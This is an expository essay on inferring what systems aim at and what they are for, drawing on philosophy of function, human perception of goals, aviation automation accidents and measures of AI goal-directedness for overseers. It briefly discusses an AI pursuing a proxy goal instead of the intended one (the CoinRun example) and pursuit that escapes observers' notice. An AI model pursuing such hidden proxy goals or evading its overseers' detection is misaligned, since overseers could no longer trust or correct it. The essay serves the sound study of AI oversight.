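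The AI may also have learned to pursue a proxy, such as its own idea of health, instead of the outcome that the observer measures. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the measured outcome are also healthy by the proxy, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, both limits are −1 again. This is a realistic worry, because the CoinRun agent's proxy matched the intended goal almost perfectly until someone moved the coin.

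Under the original assumptions, though, the theorem can also guarantee that the AI will avoid a particular treatment. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients already have Z = 1. Among all patients, 80 per cent have Z = 1 and become healthy after treatment 1, compared with 40 per cent after treatment 0. If everyone takes the second drug, treatment 1 will make at least 80 per cent of patients healthy, while treatment 0 will make at most 40 + 10 = 50 per cent healthy. The AI will therefore not choose treatment 0 for patients who take the second drug, whatever it believes about the remaining 10 per cent.

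Such limits may be enough for an overseer who mostly wants to know that a system won't take one particular dangerous action. Testing the system in several environments can narrow them further. But a guarantee is easiest to get for situations that were common in the earlier data, and overseers usually worry most about situations that were rare or absent.

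## Does a system's goal show what the system is for?

Suppose an observer has correctly identified that a closed cabinet's goal is to keep the air inside at about 37 degrees Celsius. The observer has chilled the cabinet, warmed it and carried it to a colder room, and each time the air has returned to 37 degrees. The cabinet could still be for hatching hens' eggs or for growing bacteria from hospital patients, since both need roughly that temperature. More tests of the cabinet won't show which, because a farmer and a hospital could have bought the same model.

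Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact settles what a system is for. Their usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound with every beat. People say that the heart is for pumping and not for throbbing, and a theory of function should explain why.

### Why the heart is for pumping

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. In his analysis, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they can clear water from the glass. Natural selection similarly explains why hearts are there, since earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood and not by throbbing.

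Wright's analysis gives functions to some things that have none. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a stream. The current would wash the small rock away if the larger one were not resting on it, so the small rock is there because it holds up the larger one. But holding up the larger rock is not its function.

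Later theories exclude the rock by saying more about the history that a function requires. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) extends the idea to tools, words and customs. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because of an effect they had. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it. A newly invented can opener copies nothing, but its function is to open cans, even if it never opens one, because its inventor made it for that purpose.

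*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) rejects the assumption that functions explain why things are there. Cummins points to the contractile vacuole, a structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Some of their marine relatives also have one, even though they have no excess water to remove. Whether an organism has the structure depends on its genes, and mutations alter genes whether or not the result is useful. This seems right about individual organisms, but Cummins accepts that selection removes bad genetic plans and so helps explain why organisms of a certain kind exist at all. That may be enough to support Millikan's and Neander's selection-based accounts of function.

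Cummins thinks scientists ascribe functions to explain how a larger system does something. An assembly line can build a car because each worker can do one simpler task and the line puts the tasks in the right order. A worker's function is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line builds the car. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body, and its throbbing plays no part in that explanation.

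One could easily devise an explanation that mentions the heart's sound. Cummins imagines someone explaining the "circulatory noise" of mammals by saying that each part makes its own sound and the heart adds the throb. This might be true, but Cummins thinks the explanation has little value. Such explanations are more useful when the parts do simpler and different things from the whole, and when their organisation is complex. Here, small noises merely add up to a bigger one. Cummins allows that the heart could function as a noise-maker in a worthwhile explanation of something psychological. If a mother's heartbeat helped to calm her baby, for instance, its sound would have a function in an explanation of how she calms the baby.

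On the remaining theory, a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it. Tugby attributes this view to Nagel and Boorse and illustrates it with shivering, whose function is to help keep the body at 37 degrees. Nagel's 1961 analysis was stricter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that an organism with a circulatory system pumps blood only if it has a heart. Cummins replies that artificial pumps can keep blood moving. The same problem arises without such machines, since a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste even though the right one could normally do this alone.

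Boorse instead counts the contributions that a trait typically makes to survival and reproduction. The heart's pumping qualifies, but its sound is harder to exclude than it seems. Garson describes a doctor who hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and saves the patient's life. The sound has contributed to survival, and on Wright's theory it also helps explain why the heart is still there.

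Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, answer cases like this by requiring the contribution to be regular. Hair might occasionally slow down a bullet, but that isn't its function. They suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. This handles the heartbeat reasonably well, since doctors with stethoscopes have existed for only about two centuries, but the boundary of what counts as regular enough remains vague.

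### Hearts that cannot pump, and hearts with no past

The theories disagree more sharply about a heart too diseased to pump and about the heart of Millikan's accidental double, an exact copy of a living person that forms when scattered molecules come together by chance.

| Theory | Is the diseased heart for pumping? | Is the double's heart for pumping? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects (Neander, Millikan) | Yes, because earlier hearts pumped | No, because it has no history |
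| Contribution to a capacity (Cummins) | No, because it can't pump | Yes, because it helps explain circulation |
| Contribution to a goal (Dong and Piccinini's version) | Yes, because hearts that aid survival do so by pumping | Yes, because it keeps the double alive |

The double would presumably recover from disturbances and look for food like anyone else, so it could have goals even though, on Millikan's theory, none of its organs would have a function. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She adds that nothing as complex as the double has ever arisen without the right kind of history. Goal-directed behaviour is therefore good evidence that something has a function, although it is not what gives it that function.

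If Millikan is right, an observer who finds complicated goal-directed behaviour can be confident that something in the system's past gave it a function. The observer still has to find out which function, and even a complete history might not identify just one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped them fly. Some philosophers therefore assign functions based only on recent selection.

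An observer who sees a system in only some situations may also miss some of its functions. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses female turtles, which dig nests in sand with their flippers. Digging helps explain why turtles still have flippers, so on a historical theory it is a function of flippers, even if selection did not shape them for digging. Someone who watched turtles only on the beach would correctly identify digging as a function but miss swimming.

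The goal-contribution theory helps an observer most, because anyone who knows a whole system's goal can ask what each part contributes to it. But this gives only the functions of the parts. For artefacts, Dong and Piccinini look to the users' goals, so the cabinet's function depends on whether it stands in a henhouse or a hospital. Similarly, under Cummins's theory, a whole organism has a function only as part of something larger, such as a hive, a company or an ecosystem. An overseer who wants to know what an entire AI system is for would therefore also have to study the organisation around it.

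### How engineers analyse a device

Engineers face the same problem when they take over an unfamiliar plant or design a new machine. A common method, which Gerhard Pahl and Wolfgang Beitz taught in their textbook *Engineering Design*, begins by treating a device as a closed box and listing the material, energy and signals that go in and come out. A coffee grinder takes in beans and electricity and puts out ground coffee, heat and noise. The list alone doesn't show that the grinder is for producing coffee rather than noise, just as a recording of the heart doesn't show that the heart is for pumping rather than throbbing.

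To separate them, the engineer asks why and how the device does each thing. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run nuclear plants and other complex systems, organised these questions into what he called an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same equipment at five levels. The level above explains why the equipment does something, and the level below explains how.

A pressure relief valve on a steam boiler illustrates this. Suppose the boiler normally runs at 8 bar above atmospheric pressure and its makers consider it safe up to 10. These figures and the valve's dimensions below are invented.

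| Level | Description of the valve |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Protects people and equipment from a bursting boiler |
| Abstract function | Lets energy and mass leave the boiler when too much builds up |
| Generalised function | Relieves pressure |
| Physical function | A spring holds a disc shut until steam at 10 bar lifts it |
| Physical form | A disc covering a 5-square-centimetre opening, with a spring above it |

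Reading up the table from the spring to the danger of an explosion explains why the spring holds the disc shut only up to 10 bar, and reading back down to the spring shows how the boiler's owners prevent an explosion. Rasmussen observed that the two directions also suit different problems. Physical causes, such as a cracked spring, explain why equipment fails, but an engineer needs to know what the equipment is for to say that it has failed. A valve that lets out steam at 8 bar is faulty only because it was supposed to stay shut at that pressure.

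The valve's behaviour in normal running doesn't show this purpose. Steam at 8 bar pushes on the disc with a force of 400 newtons, and the spring pushes back with 500, so the valve stays closed. An observer could record everything that entered or left the valve for ten years and find nothing. A solid metal plug would leave the same record, and so would a valve that had rusted shut, even though the rusted valve might kill someone.

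The observer could learn much more by raising the pressure. The forces balance at 10 bar, and just above that a working valve opens while the plug and the rusted valve stay shut. This test is safer on a bench than on an old boiler.

Even a successful test of a system's goal doesn't show what the system is for. Many pressure cookers have a weighted valve that releases steam throughout cooking to keep the pressure, and therefore the temperature, steady. Many also have a second valve that opens only if the first gets blocked. Tested separately, each valve stays closed at low pressure and releases steam above some limit, but the first is for cooking at the right temperature and the second is for preventing an explosion. To tell them apart, the tester needs to know the pressure at which people normally use the cooker and how the two valves work together.

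Cummins mentions a similar case in a footnote. People can properly say that something's function is to prevent accidents, even if it can't prevent them, when its designer intended it to. Cummins sets this use of the word aside because brains and societies have no designer whose intentions a scientist could consult, and because the real and intended functions of some other systems, such as complex computers, may differ. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to explain what a system can do, but a boiler inspector needs the meaning based on the designer's intention, because the rusted valve is dangerous when people rely on it to do something it can't.

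### Functions and use plans

In *Technical Functions* (2010), the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain where an inspector's knowledge of the function comes from. They hold that designers create both objects and use plans, and communicate these plans to users. A use plan is a sequence of actions that people can take with an object to achieve some aim. For a relief valve, the plan might be to fit it directly to the boiler, set it no higher than the boiler's safe pressure, keep its outlet clear and test it regularly.

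On their theory, someone who ascribes a function to an object must believe that the object has a certain capacity and that the use plan works partly because of that capacity. They must be able to justify these beliefs, for instance by testing the object or trusting an expert. The people who developed the plan must also have chosen the object for that capacity and told others about the plan. A lucky charm doesn't meet these conditions if nobody can justify the belief that it works.

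Most evidence for a use plan is in manuals, labels and training courses, or in the memories of the people who wrote them. A new plan can give an old object a new function. People took aspirin for decades to relieve pain before doctors began to prescribe low doses to prevent blood clots. Aspirin had always affected clotting, so a chemist who studied only the tablet would have found no change when it gained this new function.

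Knowing a system's function can also mislead people about its behaviour. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out when the plant sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators, who knew what the valve was for, took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut another valve in the same line.

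### When a system pursues something else

The behaviour of the boiler and the cabinet at least serves their functions when all goes well. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon has a goal that conflicts with its function, because it is organised to hunt people its designer did not mean to harm. Suppose the designer wanted it to find enemy soldiers, but it steers towards any warm body. Experiments would correctly show that it follows civilians and soldiers equally well, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that someone had built it to kill civilians.

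Under both Millikan's theory and Houkes and Vermaas's, the weapon is for hitting soldiers because its designer made it to do that. If a later owner deliberately used it against civilians, then under Dong and Piccinini's theory it would gain a new function that matched the new owner's goals, even though it would behave exactly as before. Tugby notes that a system might be goal-directed even if it came about by accident.

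Goals and functions can also differ in animals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasitic worm, lives in ants for part of its life and then needs to reach the liver of a grazing animal, such as a cow or deer. When the air is cool, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws onto it, while healthy ants stay in or near the nest. When the air warms, the infected ant lets go and climbs down, and it may climb again when it cools. Simone Nordstrand Gasque and Brian Lund Fredensborg marked infected ants in a Danish forest and reported in 2023 that temperature strongly affected whether the ants were attached to the vegetation.

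Holding on to a high perch in cool weather makes an infected ant easier for a grazing animal to swallow, which kills the ant and gets the flukes inside it to their next host. The researchers suggest that climbing down in the heat keeps the ant alive until the animals graze again. To an observer who knew nothing about flukes, the ant would seem to have the goal of staying on its perch in cool weather, but the observer might wrongly suppose that this protected the ant from damp or from predators on the ground.

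On a selected-effects theory, the climbing has a function that comes from the fluke's evolutionary history, not the ant's, because flukes that made ants climb left more descendants. On a goal-contribution theory, the climbing contributes to the fluke's reproduction and works against the ant's survival. An observer who assumed that an animal's behaviour must be for its own good could describe the ant's movements correctly, and even predict them from the temperature, but still be wrong about which organism they benefit. Someone studying an AI system might similarly assume that its behaviour served its owner when an attacker had altered it.

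### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Stafford Beer, a British theorist who applied cybernetics to management, would have objected to this separation of goals from functions. His best-known dictum is that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid in Spain, he called this a "bald fact" and a better starting point for understanding a system than assumptions about good intentions. He also saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do.

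The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the dictum in an April 2025 essay titled *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. If the dictum were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them. The hospital is trying to cure as many as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. Similarly, the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide, which is a side effect the city accepts in order to move people around. Alexander objected mainly to people who use the phrase to suggest that someone must have wanted a system's bad results.

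Defenders replied that Alexander had taken a rule of thumb too literally. Beer was warning managers against judging an organisation by its mission statement. If a programme has produced the same harm for years, and the people in charge know about it and could stop it, their stated aims are a poor guide to what the programme will do next. They may also be willing to accept the harm, since they keep the programme running.

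This defence is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the dictum. As the bus example shows, someone can be willing to accept a result without aiming at it. The dictum also fails for the relief valve, which does nothing in a well-run boiler. One could amend the dictum to include what a system would do in other circumstances, but that would remove its main attraction, which is that people can infer a system's purpose from its record alone.

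Powers's test suggests a better way to use Beer's idea. Suppose the hospital gets a more effective drug. If it were trying to cure exactly two-thirds of its patients, it would have to bring the cure rate back down. A real hospital would let the rate rise. Similarly, if the city bought electric buses, emissions would fall and nobody would try to raise them again. But if a bus broke down, the city would send another to carry the passengers.

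A bad result can return after every reform because the system settles back into an equilibrium, although it is also reasonable to suspect that someone is protecting it. Cities often widen roads to reduce congestion, and traffic then grows until the roads are full again. In 2011, the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner reported that driving on interstate highways in American cities increased roughly in proportion to the length of new lanes. The planners who built those highways wanted less congestion, and so did the drivers, each of whom had only noticed that the road was clearer than before. Beer's dictum would still make congestion the purpose of the highways, which persistently return to it.

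## How well do people read purpose from behaviour?

People watch a person, an animal or a machine for a moment and seem to see directly what it is trying to do. Hardly anyone runs Powers's test first. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1940s, often with simple shapes moving on a screen, because an experimenter can control exactly how the shapes move.

### Triangles with motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cardboard cut-outs photographed frame by frame, move in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others saw living things,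 usually people, and 19 told a connected story.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the shapes as people. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

This agreement doesn't show that the students were right, since the triangles were cardboard and had no purposes. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film led to which interpretations, not whether the interpretations were accurate. They found that the movement of a single shape was rarely enough to determine the interpretation. When the disc entered the rectangle, most students who gave a reason said it was hiding, because the triangles were fighting at the time. When the large triangle made much the same movement shortly afterwards, they said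 it was going in after the disc, probably because it then chased the disc around inside.

A third group of 44 students saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In the original film, nearly everyone saw the large triangle chase the other two shapes around the house, but in reverse the large triangle was in front. Nine students made it clear who was causing the movement. Four of them saw the small shapes chasing the triangle, and five saw the triangle leading them. Those who saw a chase thought, for example, that the triangle was a coward or had done something wrong. One of those who saw it leading thought it was a good businessman showing the others a house. The movement fitted both goals, and the students chose the one that suited the rest of their story.

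### What infants expect

The tendency to see goals in moving shapes starts early. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used the fact that infants look less at something as they get used to it and longer at something they don't expect. The infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. Some infants saw the small circle make the same jump, while others saw it go straight to the larger circle.

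The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen that movement many times and had never seen the circle go straight. Other infants had watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, and they showed no such difference. The first group apparently expected the circle to take the most direct route available.

Csibra and Gergely (1998) proposed in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that an infant needs to represent only the action, the goal and whether there is an obstacle. Despite its title, the experiment therefore does not show that infants credit a circle with beliefs and desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) report in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that infants who know any two of the action, the goal and the surroundings can infer the third. For example, if a circle jumps on its way to a known goal and a screen hides the space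 beneath the jump, infants expect an obstacle there.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether adults reason in a similar way and whether a mathematical model could predict their judgements. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a room and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A wall extended up from the bottom of the room, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and viewers rated how likely each destination was.

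The model works backwards from planning. It assumes that longer routes cost more and that the alien usually, but not always, chooses the cheaper route. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose the alien is heading for either A or B, both equally likely at first, and the gap in the wall leads straight to B. Suppose also, using invented figures, that an alien heading for A goes around the wall 60 per cent of the time, and one heading for B 20 per cent. If the alien goes around, the probability that it is heading for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. If the wall has no gap, the alien must go around it in either case, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. The viewers' judgements also depended on whether there was a gap. When an alien had passed up the gap but was not yet clearly moving towards either place, they rated A nearly twice as likely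 as B.

The most accurate version of the model, in which the alien could occasionally change its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings. A much cruder rule, which inferred the goal only from the direction of the alien's latest step, reached 0.96. The two usually gave the same answer, differing mainly when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. In those cases, people's ratings were closer to the model's. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the crude rule.

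These figures show that people's inferences were much like the model's, not that they were right. Baker and colleagues also gave viewers in the first experiment a list of possible goals, which Powers's tester has to think up without help. Even with the list, viewers made mistakes when an alien took a wasteful route. In one animation, the alien went through the gap, along the shortest path to B, and then turned towards A. Until it turned, viewers thought B was about twice as likely as A to be the goal. Under the model, the turn was probably a change of mind, but the researchers had chosen A as the destination before they drew the path.

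### How to hide a chase

In 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl measured how accurately people detect a chase. They showed people displays of several moving discs. In some, one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". The researchers varied how far the wolf's heading could deviate from the direct line to the sheep. At a setting of 30 degrees, for example, the wolf could head up to 30 degrees to either side of that line.

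People easily noticed a wolf that went straight for the sheep, but they were much worse at noticing one that could stray from that course by up to 60 degrees. Such a wolf still hunts effectively. If its direction varies evenly across that range, on average about 83 per cent of its movement is towards the sheep's current position. If the sheep stood still, nearly every step would bring the wolf closer, so its persistence on Lee and McShea's measure would be close to 1. People can therefore miss a goal that a simple count of moves would detect.

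Gao, Newman and Scholl also let people control the sheep and try to escape the wolf. People could spot and avoid a wolf that headed straight for the sheep, and a wolf that strayed very widely from that path wasn't much of a threat. People had the most trouble with wolves in between, which kept getting closer without appearing to chase anything.

Even a fairly obvious chase takes some effort to find. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, researchers compared searching for a chase with searching for objects of the same colour. Each extra object slowed the chase search about twice as much as the colour search. They concluded that chases do not "pop out" of a display the way a single red dot among green ones does.

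### Purposes where there are none

Gao's viewers missed a real pursuit, while Heider and Simmel's students made the opposite mistake and saw motives in cardboard. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen and colleagues looked for this second mistake among scientists at leading American universities, whose training should protect them from it. They asked the scientists to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some had only 3.2 seconds for each statement, while others could take as long as they liked.

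When they had to hurry, the scientists accepted about 14 percentage points more of these false explanations, compared with a difference of 3 points on control statements whose truth was not in doubt. They still accepted fewer than undergraduates or other members of the public did. But in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars, so their advantage may have come from long education rather than training in science. Kelemen and colleagues concluded that people explain nature in terms of purpose by default, and that education suppresses the habit without removing it.

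Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, challenged this conclusion with two large online studies. Earlier experiments had mixed true and false control statements. If people in a hurry simply say "true" more often, they will make more mistakes on false statements and fewer on true ones, so their average error rate may hardly change. Roberts and colleagues looked separately at false control statements, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark", and found that a general increase in accepting false statements could explain the effect of time pressure, without any hidden belief in purposes.

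Experiments like this also exclude people who answer too slowly or get too many control statements wrong. In an earlier study by Roberts and others, only 34 of roughly 83 people in the hurried group met the requirements, compared with 54 of about 55 in the other group. The researchers could therefore have been comparing different sorts of people.

This criticism seems to undermine the claim that time pressure reveals what scientists secretly believe, but it does not show that people rarely see purposes in nature. In a 2007 study that did not depend on a time limit, for instance, Tania Lombrozo and colleagues reported that patients with Alzheimer's disease accepted and preferred explanations of nature that appeal to purpose more than healthy people of the same age did.

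People seem to judge purpose quickly and fairly accurately when an agent moves efficiently towards a place they already recognise as a possible goal. They do worse when the agent wanders, and they readily attribute a purpose to behaviour that has none.

### "What is it doing now?"

Unlike viewers of Heider and Simmel's film, airline pilots have manuals, training and a fair idea of what their equipment is for. Even so, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that pilots of highly automated airliners often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

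Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings reviewed the research in their 1997 chapter *Automation Surprises*. An autopilot has many modes, settings that determine its goal, such as holding an altitude or descending at a certain rate. It can change modes without a new command, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude, and the only sign may be a few changed letters on a display. Pilots who miss the change, or don't fully understand the modes, will expect the wrong behaviour. They often discover the mistake only when the aircraft behaves oddly.

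A pilot in this position may know every goal the autopilot could have and still not know which one it is pursuing. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in the dark hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not establish exactly what had happened in the cockpit. They thought the most likely explanation was that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had left the autopilot in a mode that controlled the rate of descent. The display would have shown −33 instead of −3.3, meaning a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as the crew would have intended. In either mode the aircraft would have descended steadily, as the pilots expected.

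### The 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft faced a harder problem, because their manuals left out one of the systems acting on the aircraft. Boeing had added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle as regulators required when its nose was at a high angle to the oncoming air. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor showed that this angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

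On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down, moving the tail to a position that would keep pushing the nose down unless the pilots corrected it. The crew eventually switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. According to Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the captain afterwards reported that the speed trim system had been running in the wrong direction, and suspected a difference between the speed readings. Speed trim is an older function that moves the same part of the tail on ordinary flights. The captain had mistaken MCAS for speed trim, even though the crew had found an action that worked.

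Another crew flew the aircraft the next morning. The captain countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS's behaviour looked very much like persistence. It stopped when a pilot pressed the trim switch, but started again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor still showed too high an angle. The crew could reasonably infer that something was trying to lower the nose, but not which system was responsible or what had set it off. At one point they extended the flaps and the nose-down trim stopped, then began again when they retracted them. This was informative, but only someone who knew about MCAS, or had time to think about the pattern, could have used it.

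A September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing had assumed they would notice, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail keeps moving when it should not. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a failed sensor, which would have set off other warnings as well.

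On the Lion Air flights, the false reading made a control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the crews were also warned that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They had to decide which problem to deal with first. The trim also stopped when a pilot pressed the switch and then started again, which the usual kind of runaway doesn't do.

The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. They added that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond properly. Boeing's assessment had relied on pilots responding within about four seconds. But a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator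 in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

The crew in the second accident probably had a much better idea than the Lion Air crews of what was moving the tail, but they still could not regain control in time. In November 2018, Boeing had warned airlines that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, though the bulletin did not name MCAS. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing this fault switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. But they were flying so fast that the manual trim wheel took more force to turn than they could apply. They seem to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust.

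### When a control system hides a fault

MCAS was obvious because it worked against the pilots. An automatic system that works with them can be harder to judge, because it may compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices the fault growing.

Suppose something pushes an aircraft to the right, and the push grows by one unit every minute. The autopilot can cancel a push of up to ten units, so the aircraft flies straight for the first ten minutes. After 12 minutes, two units are left over and the aircraft is turning. But if a pilot switches off the autopilot after nine minutes, when everything still seems normal, the aircraft suddenly faces nine units of unopposed push. An observer who followed Powers's advice to look for a quantity that stays steady would correctly identify what the autopilot was controlling, but not how close it was to its limit, which depends on how large a push it was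 cancelling.

Something similar happened on 19 February 1985 to a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles. At 41,000 feet, the outer engine on the right wing lost power. The left engines pushed harder, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The natural correction was to use the rudder, but the autopilot could not move it and instead held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the controls became less effective, and the autopilot had to turn the wheel further.

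The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed. The autopilot reached its limit and the aircraft began to bank to the right. When the captain disconnected it to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and said that over-reliance on the autopilot had contributed. It also found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. For several minutes the wings had stayed nearly level while the wheel in front of the captain was turned well to the left.

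## Can the goals of AI systems be measured from outside?

Researchers testing an AI system can repeat a trial thousands of times and choose what to change, so several groups have tried to replace judgements about its goals with a score. Some scores measure how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, and others measure how hard the system tries to reach a goal someone has given it.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

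*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. By this measure, a system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it optimises a stated utility function, which scores outcomes numerically.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To score how strongly the mouse is directed towards cheese, an observer should:

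1. State the goal as a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out what a mouse with this goal would do at each level of competence. At each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that earns the right average utility, so that it assumes as little as possible about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)
3. Choose the level that best predicts the real mouse.
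4. Compare that prediction with pure chance.

For one decision between n options, the score is

E[ln p] − ln(1/n),

where p is the probability that the best prediction gave to the option the mouse took, and E is the average over the mouse's choices. Here the best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the score is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

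The table compares this with Lee and McShea's persistence, which for these mice depends only on how often they move towards the cheese.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same top score as one that always goes to it, because both are equally unlikely to be behaving that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could make the avoiding mouse's score negative. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices between two options, so scores from different environments are hard to compare.

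A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. Suppose a mouse runs to the right whenever the sky darkens, and we want to know whether its goal is to make it rain. Nothing the mouse does changes the chance of rain, so every way of behaving earns the same average utility. The most random of these is to choose a direction by chance, so assuming that the mouse wants rain predicts its movements no better than guessing at random.

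The measure does not exclude the marble in a bowl. If the lowest point of the bowl may be to the marble's left or right, the marble will always roll towards it and score 0.69, as high as a perfect mouse. Dennett's reason for dismissing the lectern does not exclude the marble either, because this formula compares a goal only with chance, not with what people already know. In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a method that estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". That method might exclude the marble, provided the observer's list of devices included one that rolls downhill.

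### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often has no particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer name a set of possible functions and take the highest score that any of them achieves. If the only outcome of interest is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the three functions that matter are those in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or does not care. In a more complicated world, the observer can train a neural network to search for the best function. The search may miss it, so the score it finds is a lower limit on the true maximum.

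The team tried this in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to get from one corner to another beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they made more of the agent's moves random, its score fell towards zero, whether or not they gave the program the reward function.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell, because an agent could now do well with less careful moves. But the score with an unknown reward stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching just those squares. An auditor who accepted the highest-scoring utility function would have concluded that the other squares were not part of the agent's goal, although they carried the same reward.

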